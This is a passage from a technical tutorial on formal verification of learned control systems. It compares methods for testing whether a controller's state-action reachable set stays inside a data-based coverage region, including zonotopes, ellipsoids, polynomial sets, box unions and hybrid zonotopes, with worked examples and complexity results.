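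For the strip, q = 0, h_1 = (1, −0.5) and h_2 = (0, 0.1). The parallelogram's centre is 0.4h_1 + 0.35h_2, and its generators are 0.2h_1 + 0.1h_2 and 0.05h_2. The coefficients of h_1 add up to 0.6 and those of h_2 to 0.5. Neither sum exceeds 1, so the test passes. The larger sum also gives the margin, since the strip could shrink to 60% of its size around its centre and still contain the parallelogram. For the rectangle, the coefficients of h_2 add up to 2.1, so the test fails.

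The test is sufficient but not necessary, because it requires coefficients that vary linearly across Ŝ_k. Sadraddini and Tedrake measured the loss on more than 10,000 random pairs of zonotopes in 3 to 10 dimensions by comparing the largest scaling of the inner zonotope that the test could verify with the largest that fits. The difference was below 1% in nearly 98% of cases and never above 10%. They found no case in the plane where the test missed a true containment, but they found one in three dimensions, where the test failed until they shrank the inner zonotope by 0.85%.

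Kulmburg and colleagues explain part of this success. They minimise the largest coefficient sum instead of only requiring it to be at most 1. The minimum is an upper bound on r, the smallest factor by which one can scale C around its centre so that it contains Ŝ_k. They prove that the minimum is at most √m times r, where m is the number of generators of Ŝ_k, plus one if the centres differ. With 24 generators and different centres, √m is 5. A minimum of at most 1 therefore proves containment, a minimum above 5 disproves it, and anything in between is inconclusive.

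The linear program is always exact if C is a parallelotope, a zonotope with as many independent generators as dimensions, such as the strip or a rotated box. Otherwise, the engineer can look at the solution of the dual program, which consists of one vector for each generator of Ŝ_k. If these vectors are all the same up to sign, the bound equals r, and a result above 1 means that Ŝ_k extends outside C.

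The proven factor is much worse than the losses in the experiments. However, the random zonotopes in those experiments had at most 12 generators, and long verifications can produce many more. For the quadrotor, the error bound alone adds six generators per step, or 300 after 50 steps, which raises √m above 17. The engineer can merge generators to limit their number, but this enlarges the set.

The gap is unlikely to disappear entirely. Kulmburg and colleagues show that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-hard, even when they share a centre and the outer one has fewer than two generators per dimension. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant approximation factor unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

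### Random search for an exit

*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose approximation factor is proportional to √(d/log d), where d is the dimension, and does not depend on the number of generators. The algorithm works for any convex set C if one can test whether a single point lies in C, so it also applies to the hull of samples.

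If Ŝ_k is not inside C, some linear inequality holds throughout C but fails at a point of Ŝ_k. The algorithm searches for such a point without knowing the inequality. After moving the centre of Ŝ_k to the origin, each run first changes coordinates so that the generators are spread fairly evenly over all directions. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a random direction from a normal distribution.
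2. Give each generator a coefficient proportional to how well it aligns with that direction, cut off at −1 and 1. The sum of the generators with these coefficients is a point of Ŝ_k, which the algorithm tests against C.
3. Shorten the generators whose coefficients were cut off, and change coordinates again to restore the even spread.

A point that fails the test proves that Ŝ_k extends outside C. If enough runs find no such point, the algorithm reports that Ŝ_k lies inside an enlarged copy of C, and the user can make the probability of a wrong report as small as desired. To verify containment in C itself, the user must run the search on an enlarged Ŝ_k. According to Eisenbrand and colleagues, Khot and Naor had already shown that no polynomial-time method can achieve a better enlargement factor, up to a constant, if it can only test whether single points lie in C.

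For a 12-dimensional coverage test, the advance is mostly theoretical so far. The enlargement includes a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The algorithm also divides the alignments by at least 64 log d in the first round, which is 159 in 12 dimensions, so most of the points it tests lie very close to the centre of Ŝ_k. An engineer looking for exits could instead round every coefficient to −1 or 1 to test points farther out. The proof does not cover this change, but any point found outside C would still be valid evidence of an exit.

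### Ellipsoids

Suppose C is the set of all z with (z − q)ᵀ Q (z − q) ≤ 1. Checking the corners of Ŝ_k is again exact but can be very slow, and Kulmburg and colleagues note that computing the exact scaling factor r is NP-hard here too. They give a semidefinite program for an upper bound on r. One way to write it is to let B be the matrix with columns g_1, …, g_p and c − q, set M = BᵀQB, and minimize the trace of a diagonal matrix D subject to D − M being positive semidefinite. If the minimum trace is at most 1, Ŝ_k lies inside C.

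This holds because, for any vector ξ with entries between −1 and 1, ξᵀMξ ≤ ξᵀDξ, and the right side is at most the trace of D. For any number of generators, the square root of the trace is at most √(π/2)·r, or about 1.25r. A trace above π/2 therefore proves that Ŝ_k extends outside C. For eight generators in the plane and a circular C, Kulmburg and colleagues obtained a bound of 3.89, while r was 3.67.

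The ellipse of area 0.31 that fits inside the strip is x² + 100(u + 0.5x)² ≤ 1, which defines Q. For the parallelogram, the program gives D the diagonal entries 0.17, 0.025 and 0.415, with a trace of 0.61. This trace is the exact maximum of x² + 100(u + 0.5x)² over the parallelogram, attained at the corner (0.6, −0.25). If the reachability tool returns an ellipsoid instead of a zonotope, a semidefinite program determines exactly whether it lies inside C.

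### Polynomial sublevel sets

Checking corners is not enough to show containment in a sublevel set, because the set may not be convex. For example, the set (z² − 1)² ≤ 0.25 has two separate pieces, and it contains both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 but not the middle.

Let C be the set of all z with μ(z) ≤ α. The verifier has to show that μ never exceeds α on Ŝ_k, and the simplest way is to bound each term of μ with interval arithmetic. Suppose μ(z) = (z² − 1)² and Ŝ_k is the interval from 0.8 to 1.1, where the maximum of μ is 0.13. In the expanded form z⁴ − 2z² + 1, the first term is at most 1.46 and the second at most −1.28, so the upper bound is 1.18 and the test fails. Splitting the interval into seven equal parts brings every bound below 0.25. The unexpanded form works without splitting, since z² − 1 lies between −0.36 and 0.21, and its square is at most 0.13.

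Affine bounds also succeed on the expanded form, giving an upper bound of 0.133, because they account for z⁴ rising while −2z² falls. Alpha-beta-CROWN computes such bounds for sums, products and neural networks, so it can bound α − μ(x, π(x)) directly over a box of states. Li and colleagues note that the verifier accepts only boxes as input domains. For a set of another shape, they put a box around it and verify an "or" condition, which here would be that every point of the box is either outside Ŝ_k or inside C.

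Sum-of-squares optimisation works with the polynomial as a whole. Let G be the matrix with columns g_1, …, g_p. The program substitutes z = c + Gξ and looks for polynomials σ_0, …, σ_p, each a sum of squares, such that

α − μ(c + Gξ) = σ_0(ξ) + σ_1(ξ)(1 − ξ_1²) + … + σ_p(ξ)(1 − ξ_p²).

Such an identity guarantees that the left side is nonnegative for all ξ_j between −1 and 1, as when fitting polynomial sets of minimum volume. For a fixed degree, the test is generally sufficient but not necessary. In one dimension, however, if μ has even degree, an identity of no higher degree is always enough. The matrix for σ_0 grows quickly: with 24 generators, it has 325 rows if μ has degree 4 and 20,475 if μ has degree 8. Solvers return approximate answers, so the engineer should require a small margin below α. A neural controller is usually not a polynomial, so this method first needs a zonotope or polynomial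 enclosure of the controller.

The table compares the tests for a reachable set with 24 generators in 12 dimensions.

| Coverage set and test | Exact? | Size of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space form, closed formula | Yes | 25 inner products per inequality |
| Hull of samples, every corner | Yes | Up to 8.4 million linear programs |
| Hull of samples, linear weights | Only sufficient | One linear program, 25 unknowns per sample |
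| Zonotope with 24 generators | Only sufficient | One linear program, 600 unknowns |
| Ellipsoid, diagonal matrix | Only sufficient | One semidefinite program, 25 unknowns |
| Polynomial of degree 4, sum of squares | Only sufficient | One semidefinite program, main matrix with 325 rows |

### Telling a false alarm from a real exit

A test can fail because the closed loop leaves C, because the test is sufficient but not necessary, because Ŝ_k is too large, or because the error bound is too loose. The quickest way to check whether the closed loop leaves C is to find a point of Ŝ_k outside C and simulate the trajectory that should lead to it.

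In half-space form, when an inequality fails, the closed formula also yields such a point if each coefficient ξ_j takes the sign of a_i·g_j. For the rectangle and the upper edge of the strip, this gives the corner (0.6, −0.09). But at x = 0.6 the controller u = −0.45x applies −0.27, and the pair (0.6, −0.27) lies inside the strip, so the corner is not a real exit. For the controller u = +0.5x, the same calculation gives (0.6, 0.3). This exit is real because the controller does apply 0.3 at x = 0.6.

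At later steps, some of the coefficients describe the starting state and others describe the model errors along the way. The engineer can read a starting state from the first group, simulate the closed loop to step k, and test whether the pair (x_k, π(x_k)) lies in C. A pair outside C confirms the exit for the learned model, but if the pair is inside, another starting state might still lead outside. Li and colleagues therefore start a gradient search from many candidates at once, moving each towards a violation and projecting it back into the permitted set.

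If the search finds nothing, the next step is to split the set of starting states and verify each part separately. Splitting the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 into three equal parts lets even the products of intervals pass, but two parts are not enough. Alpha-beta-CROWN can split a box along its longest side, or along the side whose length times its slope in the linear bound is largest. Splitting can also separate good starting states from bad ones. With u = +0.5x and starting states between 0 and 0.6, the parts below 0.1 pass the first test and the rest fail.

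In an experiment by Shen and Chou, splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the volume of the computed reachable set from 92 to 28 and increased the computing time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The benefit was smaller for a planar arm with 10 joints, where splitting the set into 512 parts reduced the computed range of the hand's vertical position from 1.23 to 0.90. The hand covered a range of 0.63 in 100,000 simulations. The true range is between 0.63 and 0.90, so the hand may be able to reach some positions that the simulations missed.

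The verifier can also tighten the enclosure. Shen and Chou reduced its volume from 92 to 18 with 20 gradient steps, although this took 108 milliseconds. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines the controller and the dynamics of all time steps in a single computation, which keeps the links between steps as well as those between state and action. If the bounds are too loose, the method splits the range of a state at any step or treats the two cases of max(0, t) separately. The disturbance at each step is an additional input, and the model error could be added in the same way.

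Neither splitting nor a tighter enclosure helps if the error bound causes the failure. Suppose the controller is u = −0.3x, the model is g(x, u) = x + u, and the system starts between 0 and 0.4. The deviation from the middle of the strip is 0.2x, so the pair stays covered as long as |x| is at most 0.5. Without model error, the state shrinks toward 0. With an error bound of ε = 0.2, the upper end of the reachable set grows from 0.4 to 0.48 and then to 0.536, which exceeds 0.5, so the test fails at step 2. Splitting doesn't help because starting from the single state 0.4 gives the same upper end. With ε = 0.15, the set never goes beyond 0.5, and the test passes at every step.

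To recognise this case, the engineer can repeat the simulation with an error of up to ε added at each step. If the trajectory leaves C only when these errors are included, the remedy is a better model or error bound, not more computation.

Li and colleagues run the quick checks first. Their verifier searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds without splitting, and then starts to split while still searching for counterexamples within the parts. If it reaches its time limit, the result is inconclusive. A coverage test must treat an inconclusive result as a failure, because the error bound applies to the next prediction only if all of Ŝ_k lies inside C.

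## Testing containment in a union of sets

A point lies in a union if it lies in at least one member, so a verifier can check the members one at a time. A whole set, however, can lie in the union without lying in any single member. For example, [0.3, 0.8] lies in the union of [0, 0.6] and [0.5, 1] but in neither interval alone. Splitting it once at 0.55 proves containment, because [0, 0.6] contains [0.3, 0.55] and [0.5, 1] contains [0.55, 0.8].

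As with sublevel sets, checking only the ends or corners would not be enough, because a union can have gaps.

Splitting also removes the false alarm at the point 0.5 in the trusted-domain example. Knuth and colleagues' simple test raised that alarm because no single ball contains the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. Two balls together cover the interval, and after one split at 0.5, each half lies inside one of them.

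### Recursive splitting

Suppose the computed state-action reachable set Ŝ_k is a zonotope. To split it, the verifier picks a generator g_j and lets its coefficient run from −1 to 0 in one part and from 0 to 1 in the other. Each part is again a zonotope, with g_j/2 in place of g_j and a shifted centre, and each action stays linked to its state. The verifier starts with the whole of Ŝ_k and repeats these steps:

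1. Ignore every member of the union that the part does not touch.
2. If one remaining member contains the part, mark the part as covered.
3. Otherwise, test a few of its points, such as the centre and some corners. If one of them lies in no member, stop, because Ŝ_k is not contained.
4. Otherwise, split the part and repeat. If it is already smaller than a chosen minimum size, stop and treat the test as failed.

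The method relies on a principle that *On the quantum time complexity of divide and conquer* (2023) states for boxes: a box has an uncovered point exactly when one of its sub-boxes does. The parts can therefore be tested in any order or in parallel. Unlike splitting the starting states, the method doesn't require recomputing the reachable set, but it also doesn't make Ŝ_k tighter.

Splitting eventually succeeds if the members overlap enough. The two intervals above share a stretch of length 0.1, so any part of [0, 1] no longer than that lies in one of them. If the members only touch, as grid cells do, halving may never finish. For example, if the members are [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], repeatedly halving [0.3, 0.8] never cuts at exactly 0.5, so one part always straddles that point. Cutting along the faces of the boxes avoids this problem. N boxes have at most 2N faces across each axis, so in d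 dimensions these cuts leave at most (2N + 1)^d cells, each wholly covered or wholly uncovered. For 10 boxes, that is 441 cells in the plane but about 7 × 10^15 in 12 dimensions.

Suppose the union consists of balls of radius r, and every point of Ŝ_k is within b of a sample, with b < r. A part is then certain to pass if all its points are within r − b of its centre. With r = 0.5 and b = 0.4, dividing a unit square into equal squares that meet this condition takes 64 squares, and dividing a 12-dimensional unit cube in the same way takes about 10^15 cubes. Splitting only the parts that fail usually produces far fewer parts, but the amount of computation still depends mainly on the dimension.

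### The complexity of covering a box with boxes

In computational geometry, Klee's coverage problem is to decide whether n boxes cover a given box. It is a special case of Klee's measure problem, which is to compute the volume of the union. *On the quantum time complexity of divide and conquer* gives running times of O(n log n) in the plane and O(n^(d/2)) in any fixed dimension d of at least 3, the latter from an algorithm by Chan. *Minimum $L_\infty$ Hausdorff Distance of Point Sets Under Translation* (2023) notes that deciding coverage is faster than computing the volume by logarithmic factors.

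Chan's algorithm also splits, but it first simplifies the problem by removing slabs, which are boxes that span the base box along every axis but one. In a unit square, a slab might cover every point with x between 0.4 and 0.6. Because every point in this strip is covered, the algorithm can cut it out and push the two sides together.

A much faster general method is unlikely. Gorbachev and Künnemann (2023), in *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques*, report that an algorithm for Klee's measure problem whose exponent grew sublinearly in d would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard satisfiability is. Under another conjecture, about finding cliques in hypergraphs, they prove that the exponent must be at least about 1.905 in four dimensions and 2.222 in five, compared with 2 and 2.5 for the known algorithm. Their proof turns the clique problem into a set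 of boxes that rule out every candidate except a true clique, so the hard part is determining whether the boxes leave anything uncovered.

When the dimension can grow with the problem, testing whether a union of boxes covers a given box is co-NP-complete. Cutting a cube in half along each of d axes gives 2^d cells, one for each assignment of d true-or-false variables. The clause "a or not b or c" fails exactly when a is false, b is true and c is false, and the cells for these assignments form a box. The boxes for all the clauses cover the cube exactly when no assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast covering test would solve satisfiability. The problem is in co-NP because one uncovered point is a short proof that the cover fails.

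Estimating the volume is much easier. *Maximum Volume Subset Selection for Anchored Boxes* (2018) mentions a randomised algorithm that approximates it to within a factor of 1 ± ε, in time proportional to n/ε² for a fixed probability of error. But an estimate that the boxes fill at least 99.9% of Ŝ_k does not prove that they contain it.

These are worst cases, and *Adaptive Computation of the Klee's Measure in High Dimensions* (2015) points out that many instances take only O(n log n) time. *Joins via Geometric Resolutions* (2014) gives a bound for the coverage question that replaces the number of boxes with the size of a certificate. A certificate is a collection of boxes that is enough to settle the answer, and it can be much smaller than the full collection. This helps in reachability analysis because Ŝ_k often touches only a small share of the coverage set. In 12 dimensions, n^(d/2) is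 10^18 for 1,000 boxes but 10^6 for 10 boxes.

### Searching for an uncovered pair

The verifier can also search directly for a pair z in Ŝ_k that lies outside every box. Box i runs from ℓ_ij to h_ij along axis j, so z is outside it if z_j < ℓ_ij or z_j > h_ij for at least one j. This condition is a disjunction of 2d inequalities. With N boxes there are N disjunctions, and z must satisfy all of them.

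A mixed-integer program uses one binary variable for each alternative, or 2dN in total. With p_ij and q_ij equal to 0 or 1, it maximises a margin t over all z in Ŝ_k, subject to

z_j ≤ ℓ_ij − t + M(1 − p_ij) and z_j ≥ h_ij + t − M(1 − q_ij) for every i and j,

with at least one of the variables p_i1, q_i1, …, p_id, q_id equal to 1 for every box i. The large constant M switches off the inequalities that the solver does not select. If the maximum of t is 0 or less, the boxes cover Ŝ_k. If it is positive, the solution is an uncovered pair, and t measures how far outside the boxes it lies. M has to be large enough to switch off an inequality anywhere in Ŝ_k. If it is too small, the program can exclude real exits and let the test pass when it should fail.

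For 1,000 boxes in 12 dimensions, the program has 1,000 disjunctions of 24 alternatives each, and 24,000 binary variables, one per alternative. Numbering the alternatives in binary would reduce this to five variables per box, or 5,000 in total, although a program with fewer variables isn't always faster to solve.

The ranges of Ŝ_k often rule out most alternatives before the search starts. In the interval example, a point outside the first member must be below 0 or above 0.6, and a point outside the second must be below 0.5 or above 1. The reachable set runs from 0.3 to 0.8, which leaves only "above 0.6" and "below 0.5". No number satisfies both, so the test passes without trying any combinations.

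A satisfiability solver that handles linear inequalities can run the same search. It picks an alternative for each box, checks whether the choices are compatible, and records each conflict to avoid repeating it. Some of these solvers use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors at the faces of the boxes.

The search can include the controller itself instead of an enclosure of it. For a ReLU network, which is built from linear functions and max(0, t), this adds one binary variable for each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative. The search is then limited to actions that the controller applies, so any uncovered state-action pair it finds is one that the controller produces at some state in that set.

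For balls, the engineer can replace each ball with boxes that fit inside it, or use splitting, because the outside of a ball is not a union of finitely many half-spaces.

### How a hybrid zonotope stores a union

A hybrid zonotope puts all the alternatives into one set, which the verifier can then intersect, project and propagate. Bird (2022), in *Hybrid Zonotopes*, defines it as the set of all points

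z = c + G ξ + H β, with A ξ + B β = b,

where each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1 and each entry of β is either −1 or 1. The columns of G and H are the continuous and binary generators. With q binary coefficients, the union can have up to 2^q convex members.

The union of the intervals from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.5 to 1 needs one binary coefficient:

z = 0.525 + 0.25ξ_1 + 0.05ξ_2 + 0.225β.

With β = −1, the centre is 0.3 and the two continuous generators reach 0.3 in either direction, which gives the first interval. With β = 1, the centre is 0.75, and the second interval requires ξ_2 = 0. Two further coefficients and two constraints enforce this:

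ξ_2 + ξ_3 − 0.5β = 0.5 and ξ_2 − ξ_4 + 0.5β = −0.5.

If β = 1, the first constraint makes ξ_3 = 1 − ξ_2, so ξ_2 cannot be negative. The second makes ξ_4 = 1 + ξ_2, so ξ_2 cannot be positive either and must be 0. If β = −1, ξ_2 can take any value between −1 and 1. Bird's general formula for a union likewise adds one binary coefficient to switch between two sets, along with extra coefficients and constraints that turn off the generators of the inactive set. Joining N boxes one after another therefore takes N − 1 binary coefficients.

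The time a solver takes to search such a set depends partly on how the set is represented. Solvers usually start by letting each binary coefficient take any value between −1 and 1. The representation is called sharp if this relaxed set is the convex hull of the original, which gives the solver the tightest possible convex bound to start from. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) gives a formula for unions that preserves sharpness, and notes that existing methods for converting a set to a sharp form can make its description grow exponentially in the worst case.

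The intersection of two sets is exact and easy to write down. It keeps the coefficients and constraints of both sets and adds one constraint per dimension, so that the point from one set equals the point from the other. Checking whether the intersection is empty means solving a mixed-integer feasibility problem, which is NP-complete.

### Exact sets for ReLU networks

*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) shows that a hybrid zonotope can represent a ReLU network exactly. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric construction. For inputs v from −a to a, the graph of max(0, v) consists of two line segments, from (−a, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (a, a). These are two sides of a parallelogram whose fourth corner is (0, a). Ortiz and colleagues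 place a copy of the parallelogram against each of these sides. The intersection of the original parallelogram with the union of the two copies is exactly the graph.

The union of the copies needs one binary coefficient, which selects the side. After connecting the layers, each neuron adds four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and three constraints. The complete network becomes a set F of pairs (x, π(x)). Restricting F to the states in R_k gives exactly the state-action reachable set S_k. This avoids enclosing the controller in a larger set, which could cause false alarms.

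### Why containment needs the complement

Intersecting S_k with the coverage set C gives only the part of S_k that C covers. For S_k to be contained in C, it must not intersect the complement of C. A hybrid zonotope can represent this complement, but no convex set can.

Bird constructs this complement within a bounded region. A point lies in a constrained zonotope (a hybrid zonotope without binary coefficients) if it can be written with coefficients no larger than 1. For any other point, let 1 + δ be the smallest limit on the coefficients that still allows the point to be written. The complement consists of the points with positive δ. Requiring only that some coefficients reach 1 + δ would not define it, because a point inside the zonotope may also be written with larger coefficients than it needs. Bird therefore adds the optimality conditions of the linear program for δ, which ensure that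 the limit is the smallest possible. Binary coefficients encode the either-or choices in these conditions.

For a zonotope with p generators in d dimensions, the complement has 9p + d + 1 continuous coefficients, 2p binary coefficients and 7p + 1 constraints. A box has p = d, so its complement has 2d binary coefficients, the same number as in the direct search. In both cases, each binary coefficient selects a face that the point lies beyond.

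The complement of a union is the intersection of the members' complements. For 1,000 boxes in 12 dimensions, the intersection of this complement with S_k has 121,000 continuous coefficients, 24,000 binary coefficients and 97,000 constraints, in addition to those of S_k. A compact description of C does not help, because ten binary coefficients can describe a union of 1,024 sets, but the complement still needs separate conditions for each nonempty set.

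The bounded region must contain all of S_k, because the test does not detect any part of S_k outside it. Bird uses closed complements, which include the boundary of the original set. If one box ends at 0.5 and the next begins there, 0.5 belongs to both complements and the test counts it as uncovered. An empty intersection still proves containment, but a coverage set made of grid cells can cause false alarms at every shared face. Merging cells removes some of these faces, and letting neighbouring boxes overlap removes the problem if the error bound allows slightly larger boxes.

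Bird recommends the complement test for checking that a reachable set stays in the region where the model is defined. This requirement is much like the condition on Siefert and colleagues' formula. But he calls the test numerically challenging and considers it most promising when the outer set is a single constrained zonotope.

He tried complements in a planning problem where a vehicle had to avoid several obstacles in the plane. Computing each plan took 0.10 seconds on average with complements and 0.19 seconds with the usual description by hyperplanes, although the longest times were nearly equal (0.24 and 0.25 seconds). The problem had only two position coordinates, so these times are little evidence of how complements would perform on 12-dimensional coverage sets.

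### Growth over time steps

Exact reachable sets become computationally demanding over a long horizon because the set at each step keeps the coefficients of all earlier steps. For a linear system with a network controller of n neurons, Ortiz and colleagues show that k steps add 4kn continuous and kn binary coefficients. The number of coefficients grows linearly with k, but the number of possible combinations of binary values grows exponentially. If the learned dynamics are also a ReLU network, its neurons add coefficients too. With 50 neurons in the controller and 100 in the model, ten steps add 1,500 binary coefficients.

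Many combinations give empty sets. Bird stores the nonempty ones in a binary tree and, after each operation, searches only the branches below them. This avoids repeating earlier work, but the worst case remains exponential.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, limit the number of binary coefficients by using them only for unstable neurons, whose inputs can have either sign. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one time step to the next, so its output depends on earlier inputs. Their method keeps the coefficients that link successive hidden states, which makes the reachable sets exact for recurrent ReLU networks.

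To shorten the description, the method replaces the two-segment graph of an unstable neuron with the triangle that contains it. If the input ranges from α < 0 to β > 0, the triangle's area is −αβ/2. For example, the area is 0.02 for inputs from −0.2 to 0.2 and 1.5 for inputs from −1 to 3. The method ranks all unstable neurons, across all layers and time steps, by this area. It keeps the exact graph for the neurons with the largest triangles, up to a user-set limit, and uses triangles for the rest. The resulting set always contains the true reachable set, so a passed containment test remains valid. Raising the limit never makes the set larger.

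Zhang and Xu tested this on two carts connected by springs and dampers, with one recurrent network of 4 units for the carts and another of 8 units for the controller. The exact sets at steps 2 to 5 involved 3, 5, 6 and 9 unstable neurons. A limit of 9 binary coefficients therefore kept the sets exact throughout, while a limit of 2 made them visibly larger but reduced the number of possible combinations at step 5 from 512 to 4. These networks are very small, so the experiment doesn't show how loose the sets become when thousands of neurons need binary coefficients and only a few hundred are allowed.

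The same relaxation does not work for the coverage set. If all the binary coefficients in the complement of a box can take any value between −1 and 1, the relaxed complement contains at least the convex hull of the true complement. When the bounded region surrounds the box, this hull includes the box itself, so the test treats the box as missing from the coverage set. The engineer can save binary coefficients in the reachable set by relaxing them, but can save them in the coverage set only by using fewer boxes.

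### Three routes through one example

Let C be the L-shaped region from earlier, now in the plane of one state x and one action u. It is the union of two overlapping boxes. The first has x from 0 to 2 and u from 0 to 1, and the second has x from 0 to 1 and u from 0 to 2. A pair (x, u) lies in the notch if both values exceed 1.

Let Ŝ_k be a thin parallelogram with centre (0.9, 0.9) and generators (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.05). It extends from one arm of the L to the other, so neither box contains it.

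Splitting the first generator once is enough to show containment in the union. In one half, x runs from 0.4 to 0.9 and u from 0.85 to 1.45, so the second box contains it. In the other half, x runs from 0.9 to 1.4 and u from 0.35 to 0.95, so the first box contains it.

The direct search starts with four alternatives per box. Given the ranges of Ŝ_k, a pair outside the first box must have u > 1, and a pair outside the second must have x > 1. A pair outside both boxes would need x + u > 2, but x + u is at most 1.85 on Ŝ_k, so the test passes. The maximum margin t is −0.075, which occurs at (0.925, 0.925).

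The two complements and Ŝ_k together have 44 continuous coefficients, 8 binary ones and 34 constraints. Their intersection is empty for the same reason.

If the centre moves to (0.98, 0.98), the sum x + u can reach 2.01, so a triangle with corners (1, 1), (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) sticks out into the notch. The triangle makes up 0.05% of the parallelogram, so 1,000 random points would all miss it with a probability of about 61%. Repeatedly halving the first generator's range confirms that successive parts are covered, until the seventh split produces a corner inside the triangle. The direct search finds the pair (1.005, 1.005) with a single linear program, because the ranges again leave only one alternative per box. Intersecting the parallelogram with the complement gives the whole triangle.

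| Route | Centre (0.9, 0.9) | Centre (0.98, 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Passes after 1 split | Finds an uncovered corner at split 7 |
| Direct search | Passes with t = −0.075 | Finds (1.005, 1.005) with t = 0.005 |
| Hybrid zonotope and complement | Empty intersection | Returns the uncovered triangle |

With thousands of boxes, the verifier can combine splitting and searching. A few splits eliminate the parts that lie well inside one box. Each remaining part touches only a few boxes, so searching it for an uncovered pair requires far fewer binary variables.

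## Choosing and tuning a representation

The L-shaped region from the last example is useful for comparing all the shapes because its exact area is known. It is the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] with the upper right unit square (the notch) removed, so its area is 3. Suppose the samples fill the region densely, including its edges and corners. Any area that a coverage set includes outside the region then contains no samples.

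| Coverage set | Area | Share of the notch included | Greatest distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 boxes of side 0.1 | 3.00 | 0% | 0 |
| Convex hull | 3.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Balls of radius 0.1 | 3.83 | 19% | 0.10 |
| Smallest box | 4.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Smallest zonotope | 4.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Minimum-area ellipse | 5.19 | 64% | 0.60 |

The zonotope is no improvement on the box. If its centre is (1, 1), it contains (2, 2), the mirror image of the sampled corner (0, 0). Moving the centre doesn't help. The hull contains the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which has an area of 2. Any centrally symmetric convex set that contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area, so the zonotope's area is at least 4.

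The ellipse has the largest area, but 1.56 of its 2.19 units of empty space lie outside the square, and it includes less of the notch than the box does. The grid boxes match the L exactly because the L's edges fall on grid lines and every cell contains a sample. With only 1,000 random samples, about 11 of the 300 cells would stay empty and could cause false alarms.

If a square reachable set with sides of 0.02 lies in the notch at (1.2, 1.2), the box, zonotope, hull and ellipse all wrongly accept it. At (1.54, 1.54), the hull rejects it and the other three still accept it. At (1.9, 1.9), only the box and the zonotope accept it. The balls and the small boxes reject it in all three places.

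A low-degree polynomial does no better than the convex shapes. For dense, even samples, the inverse Christoffel function with k = 2 has its largest value on the L, 30.5, at the corner (0, 0). At (1.2, 1.2), in the notch, it is only 5.3, below its average of 6 over the samples. With the threshold at the maximum, the set reaches (1.57, 1.57) on the diagonal, slightly farther than the hull. An engineer who chooses a polynomial to exclude a notch therefore has to check that its degree is high enough.

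### What each shape costs

In the table below, N is the number of samples, d is their dimension, and the reachable set is a zonotope. For the polynomial, s is the number of monomials of degree at most k.

| Coverage set | Storage | Membership | Containment | Gaps in the data | One outlier | More dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull of samples | Up to N·d numbers | One linear program | One large linear program, sufficient only | Filled | Adds a spike | Excludes most new samples |
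| Rotated box | d(d + 1) numbers | 2d inequalities | Closed formula, exact | Filled | Stretches whole sides | Stays cheap, but round data leave the corners empty |
| Zonotope with p generators | d(p + 1) numbers | One linear program | One linear program, sufficient only | Filled | Stretches whole generators | Stays cheap if p is small |
| Ellipsoid | d(d + 3)/2 numbers | One formula | One semidefinite program, sufficient only | Filled | Swells the set, less so for the minimum-volume fit | Stays cheap, but fits box-like data poorly |
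| Polynomial sublevel set | About s²/2 numbers | One evaluation | Bounds or sums of squares, sufficient only | Open at high degree | Raises the threshold everywhere | s grows roughly like d^k |
| Union of balls | N·d numbers | Nearest-neighbour search | Splitting, exponential at worst | Open if wider than 2r | Adds one ball | Needs exponentially more samples |
| Union of grid boxes | Up to N·d numbers | One lookup | Splitting or mixed-integer search | Open if wider than two cells | Adds one box | Needs exponentially more samples |

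Shapes that exclude gaps in the data need many samples and computationally intensive containment tests, while shapes with faster tests include the gaps. The choice therefore depends mainly on the number of dimensions and on whether the data have gaps.

In few dimensions, a union of boxes is the natural choice. On a grid with 20 cells per axis, it takes about two million uniform samples to fill all 160,000 cells of a four-dimensional box, and about 50 million to fill a five-dimensional one. A dataset the size of the quadrotor's, with nine million samples, could therefore fill such a grid in four dimensions but not in five. This limit is rough because data that occupy only a small part of the space need fewer samples. If the engineer has a Lipschitz bound on the model's error, balls are better because the bound gives their radius a direct meaning.

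In many dimensions, if the data form one compact cloud, I would start with a rotated box and add inequalities. The limit for each extra direction a is the largest value of a·z_i over the samples. On the L, adding the limit x + y ≤ 3 to the box gives exactly the convex hull. In 12 dimensions, 288 inequalities are enough to bound every coordinate and the sum and difference of every pair of coordinates. Testing a reachable set with 24 generators against them takes 7,200 inner products, and the test is still exact.

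One can also intersect coverage sets of different shapes, since a reachable set lies in the intersection exactly when it lies in each set. The intersection of the smallest box and the minimum-area ellipse around the L has an area of 3.64, compared with 4 for the box and 5.19 for the ellipse. Each additional shape requires one more test and can shrink the coverage set but never enlarge it.

For clustered data, the engineer can fit one such shape to each cluster and test the reachable set against their union. Clusters that touch should share the samples near their border. With samples at 0, 1, 2 and 3, separate clusters leave an artificial gap between 1 and 2. If one cluster contains 0, 1 and 2 and the other contains 1, 2 and 3, their hulls overlap. The reachable set from 0.5 to 2.5 then passes after one split at 1.5, because each half lies inside one hull. Clusters separated by a real gap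 in the data should share no samples.

None of this solves the problem of a single high-dimensional cloud with notches or holes. The engineer can split the cloud into overlapping parts, but the number of parts may grow quickly.

### Experiments in optimisation

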